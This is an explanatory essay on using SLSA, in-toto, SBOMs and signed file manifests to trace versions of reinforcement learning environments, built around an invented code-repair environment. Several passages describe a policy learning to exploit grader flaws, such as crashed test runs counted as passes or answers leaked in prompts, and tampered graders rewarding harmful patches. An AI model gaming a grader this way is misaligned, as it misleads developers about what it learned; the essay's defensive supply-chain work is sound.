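# Applying SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials to reinforcement learning environments

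## What a training environment contains and what supply-chain records say

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a piece of software before someone runs it: the source code, the libraries that code imports, the machines that compile and package it, and the registries that distribute it. Several standards define machine-readable records of this history. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and in-toto cover how the software was produced. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists what the software contains. When someone finds a malicious or broken library, security teams use these records to check whether their own software includes it.

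Reinforcement learning environments are software as well. An AI developer has a language model attempt tasks in an environment, scores the attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If the scoring code has a bug, the model learns from the faulty scores, and fixing the code later doesn't undo what it learned. A developer who finds a bad part in an environment therefore needs to know which training runs used it. The four standards are the obvious place to look for a way to track this, but they were developed for ordinary software, and an environment has parts that most ordinary software lacks.

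### From an attempt to a changed model

A training run starts from a language model that can already write passable text and code, usually called the policy during training. The training system gives the policy a task, the policy works on it, and a grader (some code, a set of tests, another model, or a mixture) turns the result into a number called the reward. The record of one attempt and its reward is called a rollout. After each batch of rollouts, the training software changes the policy's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. It also periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

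Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe one such run in more detail than most developers give. Their model has 106 billion parameters, and each batch held 256 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or 4,096 attempts. What counts for the update is how a rollout did compared with the others on the same prompt. If S_i is the reward of rollout i in a group of G, its "advantage" is

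A_i = S_i − (S_1 + … + S_G) / G.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat the successes and less likely to repeat the failures. If one of the four succeeded only because of a flaw in the grader, it gets the same +0.75 as the legitimate successes. A grader that is right most of the time but has such a flaw is more worrying than one that gives every attempt a reward of 1, because in that case every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

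The standard formal description separates the environment from the task. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on over 2,000 publications, defines the environment as a triple ⟨S, A, P⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of available actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the policy takes action a in state s. The task adds a reward function R, a distribution ρ₀ over starting states, a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count, and a horizon H at which the attempt ends. When the task is to repair code, files determine most of these elements. The starting files fix ρ₀, the shell and installed libraries determine P, and the tests determine R. A silent library upgrade changes P and an edited test changes R, so in either case the policy learns from something the developer did not mean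 to build. Developers ship the environment and task together, so the term "training environment" covers the software, tasks and scoring code in which a model acts and earns reward.

### The parts of a training environment

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-3, builds its environments with an open-source library called verifiers. (In SLSA, a "verifier" is instead a party that checks records.) Each environment is an installable Python module. Its dataset has one row per task, containing the prompt and whatever is needed for scoring, such as a reference answer or test cases. A rollout method runs an attempt to its end and collects the data for training. A "rubric" holds one or more reward functions and the weights for combining them, and a loading function sets everything up. This package code is the part of a training environment that looks most like ordinary software.

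Much of what the policy interacts with is outside the package. When an attempt involves running code, the code usually runs in a container, which is an isolated set of processes with its own file system. The container starts from an image, which bundles the system tools, the libraries and the project to work on. For its code-repair environments, Prime Intellect hosted over 20,000 images with GitHub repositories already installed. Senghaas and colleagues report that the policy explores the repository with shell commands and a file editor for at most 200 turns, after which the repository's test suite runs to check whether the right tests have gone from failing to passing.

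Task data consists of prompts, starting files, reference answers and hidden tests (tests the policy does not see while it works). It has its own supply chain. The INTELLECT-3 mathematics environment has 21,200 problems from four earlier collections. Prime Intellect had a small Qwen model attempt every problem eight times and used the solve rates to filter out problems that were too easy. The set that reached the policy therefore depends on the four collections, the filtering procedure and the particular Qwen model used, none of which would appear in a list of the package's Python libraries.

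Graders range from a few lines of comparison code to a second neural network, and a single environment may use both. In the mathematics environment, the math-verify library compares the policy's final answer with the reference. Senghaas and colleagues found that this rule-based check alone rejected a "non-negligible fraction" of correct answers, so they added a judge model, a language model that scores answers, to recheck every answer the rules marked wrong. The reward for a correct answer now depends on both the library and the judge's weights. A developer who runs the judge from a file of weights can keep that file, but one who calls a judge on another company's servers has no copy of it, and the company may change the model without changing its name.

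Other outside services cause the same difficulty. INTELLECT-3's web-research environment sends the policy's queries to Serper, a commercial search service, and lets the policy open the pages it returns. The same query may return different pages a month later, even if no file the developer controls has changed.

### An invented example: repair-env

Consider an invented code-repair environment, repair-env, with round numbers. It is much smaller than the real ones but has nearly all of their parts.

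| Part | In repair-env | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Package code | A Python package, version 1.4.0, and the libraries it imports | Package registry |
| Container images | 40, one per code repository, with 50 tasks on each | Image registry |
| Task data | 2,000 tasks, each with a prompt, starting files and a reference fix | A dataset file that the package downloads on loading |
| Hidden tests (also task data) | One test file per task | A private store, apart from the images |
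| Grader | A script, grade.py, that runs the hidden tests and computes the reward | Inside the package |
| Judge model | A language model that an outside company hosts | The company's servers, over the network |

One task might be to fix a date-parsing library that crashes on 29 February. The policy gets a bug report, inspects the container, edits some files and submits. Then grade.py copies the hidden tests into the container and runs them. If they pass, the script sends the policy's changes to the judge and asks whether they fix the bug or only get around the tests. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and the judge approves, and 0 otherwise.

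### How an environment reaches a training run

Many training frameworks keep their environments as subfolders of the main training repository. Senghaas and colleagues object that this makes versioning harder and forces outside contributors to navigate the whole codebase. Their alternative is the Environments Hub, an open registry where each environment is a standalone Python module with a standard entry point and dependencies that can be pinned to exact versions. The training system loads an environment by its module identifier, so researchers can publish an environment and train on it without changing the training code. By late 2025, contributors had released more than 500 environments on the Hub, and INTELLECT-3 used a small part of them.

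Packaging environments separately from the trainer gives each one a name, a version and a release history, which fits the supply-chain standards. But it also means someone has to record which version of which environment a run loaded. When environments sit in subfolders of the training repository, a single commit identifies both the trainer and the environment code. A run may load several environments, since the same library can merge many into a single object, joining their datasets end to end and using a task identifier to route each row to the right grader. The Hub makes it possible to pin the versions of an environment's libraries, but the package author still has to do it. Pinning the libraries also doesn't pin a judge or search service that the environment calls over the network.

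### What can go wrong

A changed grader, altered tasks or a compromised dependency can teach the policy something that its developer did not intend. The SLSA specification catalogues attacks on ordinary software, and several apply to training environments with little change. In the Codecov case, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which users downloaded the product. An attacker could similarly replace the repair-env package with a copy whose grade.py also rewards patches that switch off a security check. In the event-stream case, the attacker controlled a harmless-looking dependency and published a malicious version of it with no matching change in the source code. A similar attack on repair-env might target the small library that grade.py uses to read test results. An attacker with access to the repository that holds the task data could rewrite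 the hidden tests directly, much as attackers broke into the PHP language's server and added two malicious commits to its source code.

Ordinary mistakes do the same damage without an attacker. The answer-checking rules that rejected correct mathematics are a mild example. For a more serious one, suppose that grade.py in version 1.4.0 of repair-env counts a crashed test run as a pass. Some of the policy's patches crash the test run, the judge accepts a few of these, and they earn full reward. Evaluation scores may not reveal the problem. Prime Intellect's library uses the same scoring code for training and evaluation, which keeps the two consistent, but a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in the grader will also do well on any evaluation with the same flaw.

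When the maintainer of repair-env finds the bug some months later, releasing version 1.4.1 fixes the package but not the affected checkpoints. An investigator then has to find out which runs used the faulty package. Reinforcement learning runs are the first place to look, but other training stages may also have used it. For INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, work through environments on the Hub to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns by imitation. A faulty environment could affect a model through those examples too.

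Even when a run used an environment, a faulty task in it can stay in the dataset for the whole run without changing the model's weights. INTELLECT-3's training software, for example, stops sampling a problem once the policy solves it every time, and it discards groups of rollouts in which every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded. Someone with full rollout logs could establish that a task had no effect, but anyone with only a list of environment versions should count the run as affected.

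A good record is as useful for clearing runs as for implicating them. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations say that if a newly reported vulnerability affects a component absent from an ordinary software product's SBOM, the recipient should be able to conclude that they are safe. A laboratory with hundreds of past runs would want the same assurance about a faulty grader, but the grader's absence from a run's record shows that the run didn't use it only if the record is complete.

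### Digests, signatures, attestations

The standards share a small vocabulary, in which the things they describe are called artifacts. SLSA defines an artifact as "an immutable blob of data", such as a file, git commit, directory or container image, and it need not be software. The package, images, task data, hidden tests and grade.py in repair-env all qualify, but the hosted judge does not, at least for the developer of repair-env, who has no blob to identify.

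A digest is a short fingerprint of an artifact. A hash algorithm such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one byte of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. A digest is therefore a safer name than a version number, because whoever runs a registry could later attach the label "1.4.0" to a different file. CISA's 2026 minimum elements include both the digest and the name of the algorithm, which the 2021 version left out. Digests are harder to use for container images and for tasks that a program generates during the run.

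A digital signature ties a piece of data to the holder of a secret key. CISA says a signature on an SBOM gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The signed information can still be false if the signatory was mistaken or lying.

Provenance is a record of where, when and how an artifact was produced, and from what inputs. SLSA's description also includes who or what built it. An attestation is a signed statement that binds a claim to an artifact's digest. In plain words, an attestation for repair-env might read: "the package with this digest came from that commit of the source repository, and this build platform built it", signed by the build platform. A build platform is the system that people trust to run a build faithfully and record its provenance. Attestations can also carry other kinds of claims, such as test results.

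An SBOM is what CISA calls a "nested inventory". It lists a piece of software's components, their subcomponents and so on, and how they relate to each other. Under the 2026 guidance, whoever writes the SBOM should mark a missing required item as unknown or state that they are withholding it. An accurate entry for the hosted judge would need to mark some items this way.

### Who maintains the four standards and how they fit together

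SLSA is the Open Source Security Foundation's set of guidelines for producing software in a way that others can check. Version 1.2 of the specification has separate tracks for builds and source code. Each track has levels, and records at higher levels are harder to forge or evade. SLSA mainly addresses tampering, by helping users check whether a package really came from the source and process its producer claims. The specification explicitly excludes code quality from its scope.

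In-toto began as a research project at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering and now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which promoted it to its highest level of maturity in April 2025. It covers every step from writing software to installing it and, according to CNCF (2025), produces a record showing whether authorised parties carried out each step in the correct order. The project also maintains a general format for attestations, in which the part that holds the claim is called a predicate. It offers ready-made predicates for common cases and a procedure for proposing new ones. That procedure matters for training environments because the ready-made predicates may be a poor fit for a claim like "somebody ran all 2,000 reference fixes and the hidden tests passed".

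CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two SBOM formats in wide use. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project that originally focused on the licensing, security and composition of software. SPDX version 2.2.1 is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021. Version 3.0 extends the format to AI models and datasets, and ISO lists it as a draft that will replace the 2021 text. A first release candidate of SPDX 3.1 followed in January 2026. CycloneDX started in 2017 in the OWASP community, a network of people who work on software security, according to the *Overview* by Ecma International, a standards body. The OWASP Foundation now develops CycloneDX with an Ecma technical committee, and Ecma publishes it as ECMA-424. CycloneDX also has a machine learning variant, the ML-BOM. Version 2.0 of CycloneDX has been announced for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December.

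These projects overlap less than their descriptions suggest. The SLSA specification calls in-toto the "unopinionated layer" because it can express any claim about a supply chain, while SLSA defines which claims a producer must make to reach a given level. The specification recommends using in-toto attestations to record SLSA provenance. It also borrows a comparison with food, in which an SBOM is the list of ingredients and SLSA is the set of handling rules that makes the list believable. An SBOM aims to list every component, with versions and licences, whereas SLSA provenance describes build inputs more coarsely and lists dependencies only on a best-effort basis. SLSA's maintainers considered using existing SBOM formats for provenance but decided that they did not fit. Provenance can, however, cover how an SBOM was made, so that a reader knows which system generated it.

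A careful release of repair-env 1.4.0 could use SLSA, in-toto and an SBOM together. The build platform would sign SLSA provenance for the package. Whoever checked the tasks would sign an in-toto attestation with the result, and an SBOM in either format would list the libraries in the package and in each of the 40 images. These records describe repair-env at release, before any run had loaded it, so the training system has to record which runs load it.

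## How to identify an exact version of an environment

Every in-toto attestation identifies its subject, the artifact that the claim is about, by digest. Computing the digest of a single file is easy, but the parts of repair-env are spread over several places, so someone has to decide which bytes count as repair-env 1.4.0 before anyone can sign a claim about it.

An investigator who learns that grade.py was faulty will search the records of past runs for the faulty file's digest. If the recorded digests don't cover some part of the environment, two runs with matching records may have used different tasks.

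### Labels, tags, lockfiles and digests

Developers already have several ways to identify a version of a piece of software, and most of them cover only part of an environment.

| Identifier | What it fixes in repair-env | A change that leaves it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Version label, such as "1.4.0" | Nothing by itself, since it is only a name | Someone uploads a different package under the same label |
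| Mutable tag, such as "latest" | Nothing beyond the moment of download | The maintainer moves the tag to a rebuilt image |
| Lockfile | The exact versions, and often the digests, of the Python libraries | Someone edits grade.py or a prompt |
| Image digest | Every file in one container image | The maintainer replaces a hidden test, which grade.py copies in only after the policy submits |
| Manifest of file digests | Every file on the list | Someone changes a file that isn't on the list, or the company that hosts the judge swaps the model |

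Pinning the package doesn't pin the task data, which repair-env downloads when it loads. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes the same weakness in systems that serve AI models. The serving platform typically downloads the weights from a mutable reference without verifying them, so an attacker who takes over the storage can substitute other weights. The paper proposes pinning an expected digest and refusing to start if the download doesn't match. Since a model is usually a directory of files, the pin should be a digest of a list of file digests. An environment can pin its task data in the same way.

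### How a signed manifest works

A manifest, in this sense, is a list of files with a digest for each. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a specification for signing such lists, which the Open Source Security Foundation introduced in June 2025. Its designers had AI models in mind, which usually consist of several weight files plus configuration and other supporting files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the procedure:

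1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file. It can work on many files in parallel and can hash very large files in pieces.
2. It lists the file paths with their digests and puts the list into a canonical form, meaning a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same list.
3. It can then hash the list itself, which gives a single "root hash" for the whole collection.
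4. The publisher signs the list, either with a long-lived key or with a short-lived certificate tied to an account.
5. The tool saves the list and signature in a separate file and leaves the original files as they were.

If pᵢ is the path of file i, dᵢ is its digest and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, one simple form of the root hash is

R = H((p₁, d₁), (p₂, d₂), …, (pₙ, dₙ)).

Editing a file changes its digest d, renaming it changes its path p, and either change gives a different R. To check a download, the recipient first verifies the signature and decides whether to trust the signer. The verification tool then recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows verification failing for a language model after someone deletes its configuration file.

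One signature over the whole list is safer than one signature per file. Red Hat points out that if a publisher signs files separately, users can mix files that were never meant to go together. In repair-env, someone could combine the grade.py of an old release with the hidden tests of a new one, and every signature would still be valid. The recipient also has to compare the whole list with the files received. *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, a developer's note in the signing tool's code history, warns that checking only whether each file's digest appears somewhere on the list can miss a deleted file or two files with swapped names. If two hidden tests in repair-env swapped names, both digests would still be on the list, but grade.py would run each test on the wrong task.

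The project's documents differ on the subject of the attestation. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the manual for its version of the tool, describes the subject as the full list of paths and digests. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a proposal by ralphbean on the project's GitHub page, makes the root hash the subject instead. The root hash is more convenient for tracing, because one short string in a run's log is then enough to identify the environment. CoSAI likewise suggests using the root hash to refer to a model from other documents, such as SLSA attestations.

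The check can still miss some files. The tool ignores git-related files by default, and the signer can exclude others. According to Sigstore's *Releases* page, version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the directory but not in the manifest. That option would be risky for an environment with Python tests. Pytest, a common test runner, automatically loads files named conftest.py from the test directories, and these files can change how tests run and what results are reported. With the option turned on, a check of repair-env would not detect an added conftest.py.

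### Signing datasets and environments

The hashing procedure works on any files, not only model weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) includes datasets among the files that one signature can cover. Dedicated support for datasets was still planned when the tool launched in April 2025, and *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) named dataset signatures as the next step. Google (2025) described the same plan and said that richer signed records could automate much of the response to a compromise. In *From Model to Trust*, a talk in July 2025, Maruseac imagined using these records to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset. The maintainer of repair-env would need to do something similar.

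A developer could run the existing tool on a directory of environment files and get a valid signature, but the signature wouldn't record which file is the grader and which holds the prompts. This information might go in the specification's optional annotations section, though in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed support for it as still to come. Until that support exists, each developer would need their own convention for marking each file's role.

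### A manifest for repair-env

Suppose the repair-env package consists of 12 files, including grade.py and a lockfile. The 40 container images are in a registry rather than in the directory. Red Hat's version of the tool can sign images in a registry, but 40 separate signatures would not record which images belong to which release of the package. The maintainer can solve this by writing the 40 image digests into a file, images.json, and including that file in the manifest. Another file, services.json, can record what the maintainer knows about the hosted judge.

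| Part of the manifest | Entries |
|---|---|
| Package files, including grade.py and the lockfile | 12 |
| Dataset file with the 2,000 prompts, starting files and reference fixes | 1 |
| Hidden tests | 2,000 |
| images.json, with the digests of the 40 images | 1 |
| services.json, with the judge's name and settings | 1 |
| Total | 2,015 |

A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so the digests for 2,000 files take up about 64 kilobytes. Paths and formatting bring the manifest to perhaps a few hundred kilobytes. The maintainer can share the manifest without sharing the hidden tests.

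When the maintainer fixes grade.py and releases version 1.4.1, only the manifest entries for grade.py and the file that contains the version number change. The root hash changes too, but it shows only that something is different. Comparing the manifests shows that the tasks, tests and images stayed the same. The digest of the faulty grade.py also helps find older releases with the same bug. If the faulty file first appeared in version 1.2.0 and nobody edited it until 1.4.1, every manifest from 1.2.0 until the fix contains that digest.

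The entry for the dataset file is less informative because a single digest covers all 2,000 tasks. Correcting one prompt changes the digest, but the new digest doesn't show which task changed. A maintainer who wants to trace individual tasks could store each one in its own file, which would add about 2,000 entries.

The training system also has to check the files it loads. Kliukovkin argues that this check belongs in the component that downloads the files, because earlier components have only a reference to them. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The source of the expected digest also matters, as *Caleta* (2026), a paper on running language models locally, notes about checksums in general. If repair-env downloaded the task data and its expected digest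 from the same server, an attacker who controlled the server could replace both. A signature prevents this as long as the training system checks who signed.

### Identical bytes and identical behaviour

Two copies of an environment with the same digests can still give different rewards. A hidden test for the date-parsing library that reads today's date might fail only on 29 February. A test with a ten-second limit might pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. The digests identify the files that a rollout starts from, but the reward can also depend on the clock, the hardware and the network.

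Copies of an environment with different digests can behave the same. For example, rebuilding a package may change only a timestamp inside it, but that is enough to change the digest. Engineers have largely solved this problem for ordinary software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of packages in the Debian operating system are byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt under varied conditions.

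Neural networks are harder to recreate exactly. Liu and Tsai studied quantized language models, which are compressed copies that store the weights at lower precision. They tried to recreate files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed the inputs to the compression. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the exact compression recipe for each part of the network. With these, they recreated 7 of 8 files exactly on one common type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. Fixing the compiler setting raised the model's prediction error by only 0.06% on a standard measure.

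Liu and Tsai's other experiments suggest that it is unsafe to accept a file because it is nearly identical to the expected one, even though harmless differences like these are common. They tried to distinguish harmless rounding differences from deliberate tampering statistically. Their method could miss tampering spread evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights, and it did not detect a targeted edit. For tracing, it is safer to treat any change of digest as a new version and then use the manifest to see which file changed and whether the change matters.

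### Tasks generated from a seed

Some environments contain a program that generates tasks instead of a fixed set of tasks. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built one called gpu-train-debug, in which a model gets the settings and logs of a broken AI training job and must work out what went wrong. A generator with fixed seeds produces 1,877 tasks of 30 types, 1,200 for training and the rest for evaluation. A seed is a number that sets the starting point of a random number generator, so the same program with the same seed should make the same "random" choices. The grader is also a program and uses no judge model.

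A developer can pin the generator code, the seeds and the grader. Sagtani and Garg released their environment as version 0.4.1, archived the code under fixed tags and verified checksums of the input files on the training machine. The seed alone would not have been enough, because the same seed produces different tasks if someone edits a task template, and can do so after an update to the random-number library. Published recipes can also look complete but leave out details, and none of the 198 popular repositories that Liu and Tsai examined recorded the full build environment.

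For a finite set such as this one, the best approach is to generate all the tasks once, save them and include the file in the manifest. The tasks are then ordinary task data, and the seed and generator code are a record of where they came from. If a generator can produce an unlimited number of tasks, the developer has to save each task when it is drawn during the run.

The history of gpu-train-debug also shows why its name alone would be a poor record of which version was used. An early version leaked the answers through extra information in the prompts, and a simple keyword-search program scored a perfect 1.000. After Sagtani and Garg fixed the leak, the same program scored 0.296. A policy trained on the early version could have learned to look for the leaked answers instead of diagnosing the fault, which the later version would have required.

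### Tasks that adapt to the policy

A seed is even less informative when the tasks depend on the policy's performance. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 environments that become harder as the policy improves. Each has a prompt template, a program P that generates problems, and a grader. In one environment, the policy must sort a list of numbers, and the lists get longer as the difficulty level d rises.

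For each environment, the training system keeps a lowest level ℓ and a highest level h, both of which start at 0. To create a task, it picks d at random between ℓ and h, and P then draws the problem's details, such as the numbers to sort. The system also counts the attempts at level h (b) and how many of them were correct (a). Once b passes a minimum, the system checks whether a/b has reached a threshold, which is 90% in the sorting example. If so, h goes up by one. The counts then return to zero whether or not h changed. To keep old, easy problems from taking up too much of the training, the range can span at most a fixed number of levels, d_Δ, so when it becomes too wide the system sets

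ℓ = h − d_Δ + 1.

Say the range can span four levels and currently runs from 0 to 3. If the policy gets 92 of 100 attempts right at level 3, h becomes 4 and ℓ becomes 1. The environment's files haven't changed, so its manifest is the same, but the policy will stop getting level 0 tasks and start getting level 4 tasks.

A developer can put the template, generator, grader and threshold settings in the manifest, but the difficulty state has to go in the training records. It consists of four whole numbers per environment (ℓ, h, a and b), or 1,600 for all 400 environments, so saving it with every checkpoint would take only a few kilobytes. The saved state doesn't identify the tasks that the policy attempted between two checkpoints, so the training system also needs to log the environment, difficulty level and details of each problem. Without that log, recovering the tasks would mean repeating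 the training run exactly, because the difficulty depends on which attempts succeeded.

The difficulty state can also show that a grader bug did not affect a run. Suppose the sorting grader has a bug that affects only lists of more than 50 numbers. The manifest shows that a run used the faulty grader, but if h never rose high enough to produce such lists, the bug could not have affected the policy.

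### Packages and web pages fetched during a rollout

If the container has network access, the policy may install a library or open a web page during an attempt. The release manifest can't include these files because nobody knows in advance what the policy will request. As with Kliukovkin's model downloads, only a component that handles the incoming data can compute the data's digest.

For packages, the developer can block the wider network and provide a local mirror with a fixed set of files, all listed in the manifest, so that a request for a library always returns the same version. The web is too large to mirror, but the developer can send all requests through a proxy, a program between the container and the network that records the address, time and digest of each response. The proxy should also save the page itself, since a digest can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recreate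 a lost page.

A shared cache also reduces noise in the training signal, since training compares attempts at the same prompt. If a page changes between two attempts, one may earn a higher reward just because it got a more useful version. Serving the same saved copy to both attempts removes that difference.

Saved search responses record what the policy received in past rollouts, but they don't identify the version of the search service, whose index and ranking methods the developer can't inspect. If a new rollout sends a slightly different query, the cache has no saved result and the request goes to the live service, which may have changed since the last rollout.

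### Hosted judge models

The maintainer of repair-env can't hash the hosted judge's weights. They can record the model's name, the dated version if the company offers one, the instructions sent to the judge and settings such as how much randomness to allow. The training system can also log the time and full text of every reply. These records don't identify the weights or anything the company adds around them, such as compression, hidden instructions or filters. A dated model name is more specific than an undated one, but outsiders have no digest to check it against.

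The company could help by signing a statement that a given model name referred to weights with a given digest on a given date. This would fit CoSAI's general recommendation that producers sign claims about their models and let users decide whom to trust. The maintainer still couldn't recompute the digest, but could tell that the model had changed if a later statement gave a different one.

Without such a statement, the maintainer can test for changes by sending the judge the same n patches every day and comparing its verdicts. If a new model disagrees with the old one on a fraction q of patches like these, the chance that at least one verdict changes is

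1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 1%, testing 100 patches would reveal the change about 63% of the time, and testing 300 would reveal it about 95% of the time. These figures assume that an unchanged judge always gives the same verdict on the same patch. Hosted models often vary a little, so the maintainer would need to repeat each test to learn how much variation is normal. The test can also easily miss rare differences. For example, a new judge that wrongly approves one unusual kind of patch could agree with the old one on all 300 patches.

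Running an open-weights judge on the developer's own machines avoids most of these problems, because its files can go in the manifest. The developer should hash the file that actually runs, which may be a quantized copy. As Liu and Tsai explain, a signature on the original weights doesn't identify the copy, and a signature from whoever made the copy doesn't prove that they made it faithfully. The copy's digest is still enough to find affected runs.

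With a hosted judge, the investigator has to search by date instead. If the company announces that its model was approving bad patches between 3 and 9 March, the maintainer can use the logs to find every rollout the judge scored that week. If the company changes the model without saying so, the saved replies are the only evidence, and someone would have to read them to find where the verdicts started to go wrong.

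## SLSA provenance for an environment package and its source

An investigator can use a manifest to recognise repair-env 1.4.0, but not to find out how its files were produced. If one of the 40 images contains a file that nobody remembers adding, the investigator will want to know which commit, base image and build platform the image came from. SLSA's Build track covers the step from source code to finished package, and its Source track, new in version 1.2 of the specification, covers how people change the source code. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 in November and kept it compatible with version 1.1.

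### What each Build level guarantees

The Build track has three levels, and each one includes the requirements of the level below.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | The build process produces provenance | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
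| Build Level 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from them | Against tampering during the build |

The maintainer of repair-env could reach Level 1 on a laptop, with a script that records the commit and build process. Anyone could forge such a record, because SLSA doesn't require a signature at this level.

At Level 2, the build must run on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions. The service's control plane, the part that starts each build and that ordinary users don't run, writes and signs the record. If someone edits the package afterwards, its digest no longer matches the signed one. Forging the record now takes a deliberate attack, although according to SLSA, the attack may be easy.

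Level 3 makes the attack hard by requiring that a build's scripts have no access to the signing key and that no build can affect another, even through a shared cache. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker's build replaces a standard tool, and the next build on the same machine uses the malicious copy. An attacker could replace the test runner that goes into repair-env's images in the same way. A Level 3 platform prevents this by starting every build on a clean machine.

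Level 3 still assumes that the platform's administrators are honest, so whoever relies on the provenance has to decide which platforms to trust. Level 3 also doesn't require builds to run without network access, so build scripts can download arbitrary files.

### The fields of a provenance record

SLSA provenance is an in-toto attestation whose subject lists the digests of the build's outputs. The predicate has one part for the inputs, called buildDefinition, and another for the particular execution, called runDetails. SLSA defines these main fields:

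- buildType identifies the kind of build, usually by linking to a document that explains how to start one and how to read its parameters.
- externalParameters holds the inputs that the user of the platform chose, such as a repository and branch. SLSA treats these values as untrusted, so the recipient has to check them.
- internalParameters holds settings that the platform chose, such as the type of processor. They are optional, and the recipient need not check them, but they can help with debugging and incident response.
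- resolvedDependencies lists the artifacts that the build needed, ideally with an address and digest for each. If an external parameter names a branch, the entry here can give the exact commit that the branch pointed to.
- builder.id identifies the build platform, including the people and hardware behind it. This field alone should determine the Build level, so a platform with a less secure mode needs a separate identifier for that mode.
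- byproducts lists other files worth keeping, such as logs. SLSA suggests including only files that are likely to be useful later and hard to recreate.

A recipient first checks the signature, compares the digest in the subject with the file's digest, and looks up builder.id in a list of trusted platforms. The recipient then compares buildType and externalParameters with the values expected for this package and rejects any unfamiliar parameter. Checking the dependencies is optional.

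### A record for one of repair-env's images

BuildKit, Docker's program for building container images, can write SLSA provenance. Docker's *SLSA definitions* explains how BuildKit fills in each field. Here is an invented record for the image with the date-parsing library, with shortened digests and with descriptions in parentheses in place of web addresses.

```
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "repair-env/dateparse",
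    "digest": {"sha256": "5d0c…"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "(SLSA provenance, version 1)",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "(Docker's field definitions)",
      "externalParameters": {
        "configSource": {
          "uri": "(repair-env repository, tag v1.4.0)",
          "digest": {"sha1": "9b41…"},
          "path": "images/dateparse/Dockerfile"
        },
        "request": {
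          "frontend": "dockerfile.v0",
          "args": {"build-arg:PROJECT_COMMIT": "c73e…"},
          "locals": []
        }
      },
      "internalParameters": {"builderPlatform": "linux/amd64"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"uri": "pkg:docker/python@3.12",
         "digest": {"sha256": "e83a…"}},
        {"uri": "(repair-env repository, tag v1.4.0)",
         "digest": {"sha1": "9b41…"}}
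      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "(page for this particular build)"},
      "metadata": {
        "startedOn": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-03-02T09:04:00Z",
        "buildkit_hermetic": false,
        "buildkit_completeness": {
          "request": true,
          "resolvedDependencies": true
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The Dockerfile, which lists the instructions for building the image, came from commit 9b41…. The build started from a Python base image with digest e83a…. If that base image turns out to be faulty, an investigator can find this record by searching for that digest. The build argument PROJECT_COMMIT selects the version of the date-parsing library that goes into the image.

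BuildKit's provenance record can't establish a SLSA Build level by itself. In SLSA, `builder.id` is meant to be a stable name for a build platform, so that recipients can list the platforms they trust and the level they trust each one to. BuildKit instead fills in the address of the individual build, if it has one, and Docker lets the user set a different value. The address helps recipients find the build's page. To establish a Build level, the service that runs BuildKit would have to supply a stable identity and sign the record.

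The record would also be weaker if the maintainer had built the image from a local folder instead of a Git repository. BuildKit can't track all the files in such a folder, so it marks the dependencies as incomplete. The maintainer can supply a commit identifier, but BuildKit doesn't verify it, so the image could contain a leftover conftest.py that isn't in the named commit.

Docker's page lists build arguments such as PROJECT_COMMIT in the full form of provenance but is inconsistent about whether the minimal form includes them. It is safer to request the full form and check that the completeness flag for the request is true.

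### Complete parameters and incomplete dependencies

At Level 3, externalParameters must include every parameter through which anyone outside the build platform can influence the build, while at Level 2 the platform may omit some. Suppose someone with permission to start builds sets PROJECT_COMMIT to a version of the date-parsing library in which the bug is already fixed. The policy would then earn full marks from the hidden tests without changing anything. A Level 3 record must include the altered value, so a training system configured with the correct commit can reject the image.

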